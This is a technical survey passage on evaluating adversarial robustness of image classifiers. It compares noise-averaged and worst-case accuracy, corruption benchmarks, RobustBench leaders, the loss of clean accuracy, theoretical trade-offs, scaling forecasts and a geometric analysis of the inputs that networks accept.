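The simplest alternative is to average accuracy over random noise. If the noise stays inside the ball, this average is at least as high as robust accuracy, because an example with no errors in its ball is always classified correctly. The average can be much higher, as the largest recent comparison shows. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 229 models on seven datasets. The table gives its results for one CIFAR-10 architecture under uniform noise of up to 0.03, close to the usual radius of 8/255, and up to 0.12.

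| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

Noise at the usual radius barely affects the ordinary network, but AutoAttack defeats it on every image. Adversarial training raised both scores, while training on noise raised only the noise score. A high noise score therefore gives no assurance about the worst case. Noise scores also rank adversarially trained networks poorly. Across six adversarial training methods, accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 44.8% to 49.1%, while scores under noise of up to 0.03 ranged only from 99.3% to 99.6%. The two methods that did worst under AutoAttack tied for the highest noise score.

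PRBench concludes that adversarial training also improves resistance to noise more than noise training does, but this depends on which images are counted. The noise columns cover only images that each network classifies correctly without noise, whereas the AutoAttack column covers all images. Multiplying the noise scores by clean accuracy converts them to shares of all images. At a noise level of 0.03, the ordinary network scores 92.6%, the noise-trained one 93.3% and the adversarially trained one 83.5%. At 0.12, the adversarially trained network scores 79.5%, well ahead of those two, but another network, trained on Gaussian noise, scores 79.6%.

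The same issue affects ProbAcc. The formula used by Robey and colleagues compares each answer with the correct label, so a reliably wrong answer already counts as a failure. PRBench nevertheless calls their inclusion of misclassified images inconsistent, because a model that is reliably wrong is not robust. Excluding these images makes the score conditional on the clean image being classified correctly, which hides any loss of clean accuracy. At ρ = 0.01, PGD training scores 98.0% in PRBench and 82.3% in the 2022 paper, and multiplying the PRBench score by clean accuracy gives almost exactly the 2022 figure.

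Noise scores also depend on the kind of noise. At a scale of 0.08, the ordinary network scored 76% under uniform noise and 62% under Gaussian noise. A noise score is most useful when the test noise resembles the noise in the system's actual use.

Common corruptions are an attempt at that. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, applies 15 types of damage to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Some types are much harder than others, so the benchmark compares each model's errors with those of AlexNet, an early image network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at strength $s$, then

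$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of $\text{CE}_c$ over the 15 types, usually written as a percentage. If a model misclassifies 30% of blurred images on average and AlexNet 80%, the model's error for blur is 37.5%. Lower is better, and 100% means that the model does about as badly as AlexNet.

Neither mCE nor robust accuracy limits the other. Fog can change most pixels by far more than 8/255, so a model with perfect robust accuracy at that radius may still fail in fog. A model could also classify every corrupted photograph correctly and still have an adversarial example close to each one. mCE measures error under typical damage of the listed types, and developers can read the list before they train.

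### Accidents and adversaries

Critics argue that optimizing for the worst case uses a model's capacity on events that almost never happen. Robey and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy lost in adversarial training to a few rare perturbations. PRBench adds that many applications only need the risk of an error to stay below an acceptable level. Defenders reply that an adversary searches for the rare errors that barely affect an average, rather than drawing perturbations at random, and that one such error is enough for an attack.

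Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, make the critics' case with a method that gives less weight to training perturbations with extreme losses. Compared with PGD training on a CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under noise from 77.03% to 80.62% at their largest noise scale, and slightly raised clean accuracy. Accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%. They call such drops in accuracy "nominal" and consistent with their theory, which aims at overall reliability. The trade may be worth making for a camera with a noisy sensor, but it would be a poor one for a spam filter, since spammers could exploit the additional 13 points of errors.

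The lower weights also account for little of the change, since the method still reached 79.81% under noise and 32.15% under attack without them. Most of the change seems to come from how the method generates perturbations.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. An average is the right summary when the source of the changes, such as rain, does not respond to the model. Once someone can observe the model's answers and try again, a small error rate gives little protection, even against an unskilled attacker. If 1% of random perturbations cause an error, an attacker who submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of causing at least one error.

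Averaging over random draws can miss rare errors even when perturbations are accidental. If 100 random draws produce no error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million error-free draws for each input tested. This supports Carlini and colleagues' argument for deliberately searching for the worst case even when there is no attacker.

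## Comparing models and counting the loss of clean accuracy

The robust accuracies of two models are comparable only if the evaluators used the same perturbation set, equally strong attacks and the same test points. Judging which training method is better also requires that the developers used similar training data. Published comparisons often do not meet at least one of these conditions.

Small differences in procedure can change a ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out of AutoAttack and scores models on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its scores are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's for the same models. Comparisons within the paper are fair, but mixing its scores with RobustBench's could change the order of models, since the ninth and tenth on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking are 0.4 points apart.

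The choice of images can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of attack. In a tutorial, Croce and colleagues attack one CIFAR-10 model on 50 images and measure 58% accuracy under PGD and 52% under two versions of APGD. The same model scores 59.5% under the full AutoAttack on the whole test set, even though AutoAttack is stronger than PGD. With 50 images, the margin of error is about 14 points.

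Clean and robust accuracy should also be measured on the same images. *EasyRobust* (2025) measures clean accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and robust accuracy on 5,000, so the difference between the two scores reflects both the effect of the attack and chance differences between the two sets.

Training data are harder to compare. RobustBench marks models that use extra data but does not count synthetic images. The CIFAR-10 leader trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set, and RobustBench lists it as using no extra data, presumably because the image generators learned only from CIFAR-10. The table shows how much data can matter for a single architecture, WideResNet-70-16, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255.

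| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| With extra real images (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With 1 million synthetic images (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| With 100 million synthetic images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With 50 million better synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows come from the same paper, so most of the difference between them is probably due to the data. The other rows also differ in training method.

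Leaderboard entries are not always independent. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models as of February 2025 and found that three were built on the trained weights of two others. Several high rankings can therefore reflect one successful training run.

### The leading models in 2026

The table lists the top model by best known robust accuracy in each RobustBench ranking. The last column is the boundary error, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

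| Dataset and perturbation set | Date | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 2 April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | May 2026 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 10.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 3 April 2026 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.6 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | May 2026 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 18.9 points |

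These are the best results on the leaderboard, but stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the same leaders for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All four leading models come from papers that first appeared in 2023 or 2024, so the table mostly reflects methods from those years. On ImageNet, the top two models differ by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 test images.

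Clean accuracy has risen along with robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the oldest in the ranking, has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The current leader scores 6.5 points higher on clean images and almost 30 points higher under attack.

A user who cares more about clean accuracy might choose a different model. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust network with those of an ordinary network that is more accurate on clean images.

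| Dataset | MixedNUTS, clean | MixedNUTS, robust | Clean accuracy compared with the leader | Robust accuracy compared with the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.19% | 69.71% | +1.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.08% | 41.80% | +7.9 points | −0.9 points |
| ImageNet | 81.48% | 58.50% | +2.9 points | −1.2 points |

This looks like a very good trade on CIFAR-100, but RobustBench lists the CIFAR-100 version as using extra data, which may explain part of the gain. The user also has to run two networks instead of one.

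### Measuring the gap to ordinary models

A paper that reports 84% clean accuracy for a robust model leaves out how well an ordinary model would do on the same task. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the missing difference for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The gap is the robust model's clean accuracy minus that of an ordinary reference model, so a negative gap is a loss. Bunzel used several references:

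- the best ordinary model on a public list of published results
- the median model on that list
- the best ordinary model available in the year the robust model appeared
- an ordinary model with the same architecture, or a similar one if no figure existed for the exact architecture.

The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in points.

| Dataset and radius | Robust models | Against the best | Against the median | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
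|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The best ordinary model is the right reference for a company that could deploy any model. Comparing against it overstates the clean accuracy lost to robust training itself, because the best ordinary models often have stronger architectures. The median accuracy of ordinary models depends on which models are listed. The ImageNet list, for example, includes models that learned from only a few examples per class, and its accuracies range from 38.1% to 91.0%. Matching by year makes almost no difference, because ordinary models on the CIFAR datasets had come close to their current best by 2019 or 2020.

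Comparing models with matched architectures comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training, but about half of the matches are only approximate. The CIFAR-100 average also seems to contain an error. The top CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel gives its loss as 20.21 points, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. The paper uses that figure for the stand-in network on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset. WideResNet-28-10, a similar network, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Six CIFAR-100 entries use the same architecture as the top model. If all six have the wrong reference, replacing it with 80.75% would lower the average loss from 17.5 to about 15.2 points. The 14.0-point loss for exact matches is therefore more reliable, although it is based on only ten models.

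Even an exact match controls only for architecture. The ordinary networks mostly date from the original architecture papers, while many robust ones had newer training methods and millions of additional images. An ordinary network with the same advantages might do better, which would widen the gap. The reference accuracy also varies between sources. VanillaBench uses 96.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench's own copy scores 94.78%. In the $\ell_\infty$ ranking, the most accurate robust network with this architecture scores 93.69%, so its loss is 2.3 or 1.1 points, depending on the reference.

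*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) provides a cleaner comparison because it reports training three sizes of one ImageNet architecture with both ordinary and robust methods. The ordinary versions reached clean accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%. RobustBench lists the robust versions at 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76%, so robust training lowered clean accuracy by between 7.7 and 8.9 points. This is close to VanillaBench's average loss of 8.5 points for ImageNet.

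The choice of reference can change a practical decision. Suppose that a share $q$ of inputs faces a worst-case attack and that an ordinary model gets all of those wrong. A robust model is then more accurate overall if

$$(1-q)\,a_{\text{rob}}+q\,r>(1-q)\,a_{\text{ord}},$$

where $a_{\text{rob}}$ and $a_{\text{ord}}$ are the two clean accuracies and $r$ is the robust accuracy. Against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, at 99.5%, the leading robust model is the better choice if more than 7.3% of inputs are attacked. Against RobustBench's ordinary network, at 94.78%, the threshold is only 1.5%. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly, which they rarely are.

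VanillaBench ranks robust models by their AutoAttack scores, so a MeanSparse model comes first in all four rankings. None of these models comes first by best known scores, which include the attack that overcomes MeanSparse's masked gradients. The average gaps don't depend on the ranking. Some of the paper's captions contradict its tables, and the tables are the safer source. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.5%.

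The ten most robust models in each ranking lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model. Compared with the best ordinary model, they lose an average of 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 in $\ell_\infty$, versus 12.0 for all 98 models, and 13.1 points on ImageNet, versus 17.9. Better training methods and more data seem to have improved clean and robust accuracy together, though there could still be a trade-off between them for any one method and dataset.

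### Is the loss unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some problems force a choice between clean accuracy and robust accuracy. In their example, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Many weak features are each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

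For example, take $p=0.95$, $\eta=0.03$ and 10,000 weak features. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label about 51% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary that can move every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, but it cannot change the sign of the strong feature.

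| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Uses the average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% or less |
| Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy | 99% | At most 19% |

The last row follows from comparing attacked examples with genuine ones. After the shift, the weak features of a positive example have exactly the distribution that they normally have in a negative example. Only the strong feature still differs. It is +1 in 95% of attacked positive examples and in 5% of genuine negative ones. Any given input is therefore at most 19 times as likely to come from an attacked positive example as from a genuine negative one. The same holds with the labels reversed. A classifier that gets 1% of genuine examples wrong can therefore get at most 19% of attacked examples right. In general, a classifier with a clean accuracy of $1-\delta$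 has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

No training method or amount of data can remove this conflict, because the most accurate classifier has to rely on features that the adversary can reverse.

The main question is whether photographs resemble this construction, in which the two classes overlap and the same input can belong to either. Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart, at the usual radii, for a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy to exist. If so, current networks lose accuracy because of how they learn, and the loss is not inevitable for these images.

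Developers may not have enough data to find such a classifier, which could explain much of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work indicating that robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning. The WideResNet-70-16 results fit this explanation because extra real images raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. If those networks had already reached an unavoidable limit, more data could not have improved both.

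The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the radius. *RobustART* (2021) reports adversarial training on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual one. This training raised the clean accuracy of transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, but lowered that of convolutional networks. The conflict between clean and robust accuracy therefore does not apply to every radius and architecture.

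The evidence suggests that much of the current loss on these datasets is avoidable in principle. Some may be unavoidable, since attacks within 8/255 sometimes change what people see in a CIFAR-10 image. At the usual radii, no model on the leaderboard has matched the clean accuracy of the best ordinary models.

### How far larger models and more data could go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would grow with scale. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. Each training step took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, because it included a ten-step attack. They then fitted formulas for the test loss. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, their main formula would be

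$$L=0.48+\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The two fractions shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, but the 0.48 remains.

The formulas worked well within the range that could be tested. The main formula predicted losses on two sets of synthetic images that were not used to fit it. According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for its training data. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million parameters and more data then reached a measured robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network with 267 million. The model with a measured 73.71% came from a larger run with 366 million parameters and about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

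The limit near 90% is an extrapolation in two steps. The researchers first let $N$ and $D$ grow without bound, then converted the remaining loss to accuracy using a straight line fitted to their trained models:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

At a loss of 0.48 this gives 89.8%. The limit depends on the formula and the quality of the synthetic images. The second formula in the table also accounts for overfitting to imperfect images.

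| Synthetic images | Formula | Remaining loss | Predicted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as real ones | Main | 0.48 | 89.8% |
| As good as real ones | Second | 0.52 | 86.8% |
| From one of the best generators tested | Main | 0.56 | 83.8% |
| From one of the best generators tested | Second | 0.55 | 84.5% |

These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack scores tend to be about a percentage point lower. The line may also bend, since the best model's accuracy corresponds to a loss of about 0.68, well above the values in the table.

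Progress towards the limit would be slow. With the best images available in 2024, the main formula predicts that ten times as much computation would add only about two and a half points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness would take about $10^{30}$ operations, nearly a billion times more than their largest run, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The main formula predicts that the best use of that much computation, a network with about three trillion parameters trained on 45 trillion images, would still reach only about 89%.

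The human level in this estimate is the 90.46% from the team's own labelling study. Bartoldson and colleagues see its closeness to the predicted limit as support for both numbers. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because the human figure depends on an unchecked assumption and the predicted limit changes by three points depending on the formula. The $10^{30}$ estimate is best read as a forecast for WideResNets trained by one method, since a better training method could change the curve.

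### Robustness and the inputs a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) looked for a geometric reason why robust accuracy remains low. For each class, they considered all the images that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. An ordinary network classifies a huge variety of images as cats, for example, and most of them look like noise to people. If such images fill nearly all of the input space, any photograph of a dog will have a "cat" image close to it.

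To sample this set, the researchers start from random noise and follow the gradient of the class probability until it passes 0.9. They repeat this many times and measure how many directions the resulting images vary in, using the participation ratio:

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$, with the directions chosen so that the variations are uncorrelated. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others, $d$ is 10. If one of those directions has nine times the variance of each of the others, $d$ falls to 3.6.

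| CIFAR-10 images | Approximate dimension, out of 3072 |
|---|---|
| Accepted by an ordinary network | 3060 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | 250 |
| Real photographs of one class | 10 |

Across 18 networks, from an ordinary one to the current CIFAR-10 leader, higher robust accuracy was associated with a lower dimension of accepted images. The trend was similar on ImageNet, where an ordinary network's accepted images had a dimension of over 130,000 out of 150,528. In a CIFAR-10 network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest dimensions, between 80 and 140, gave samples that were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, every class had a dimension of at least 1,397 and the samples looked like noise.

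These are measured correlations, and Salvatore and colleagues rely on a simplified model for their claim that high dimension causes the weakness. In the model, the accepted images form an ellipsoid at a random position. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises towards 3072, the average squared distance to it from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. An adversary limited to 8/255 can cover a squared distance of only about 3, so the model illustrates the trend but does not explain why attacks succeed at that radius.

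The method used to measure dimension may also produce part of the correlation. Random noise varies almost equally in all 3072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the search stops early and the samples are still nearly noise, so their dimension is high. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave less of the original noise. The measured dimension may therefore partly be another measure of how easily the network's answers change.

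The 0.9 threshold is also a problem because robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary ones often give 95% or more. Multiplying a network's logits by a positive constant would change which images pass the threshold without changing its predictions or robust accuracy. None of the 18 networks had been trained to lower the dimension. A direct test would be to train two networks identically, except that one is also trained to lower the dimension, and compare their robust accuracies.
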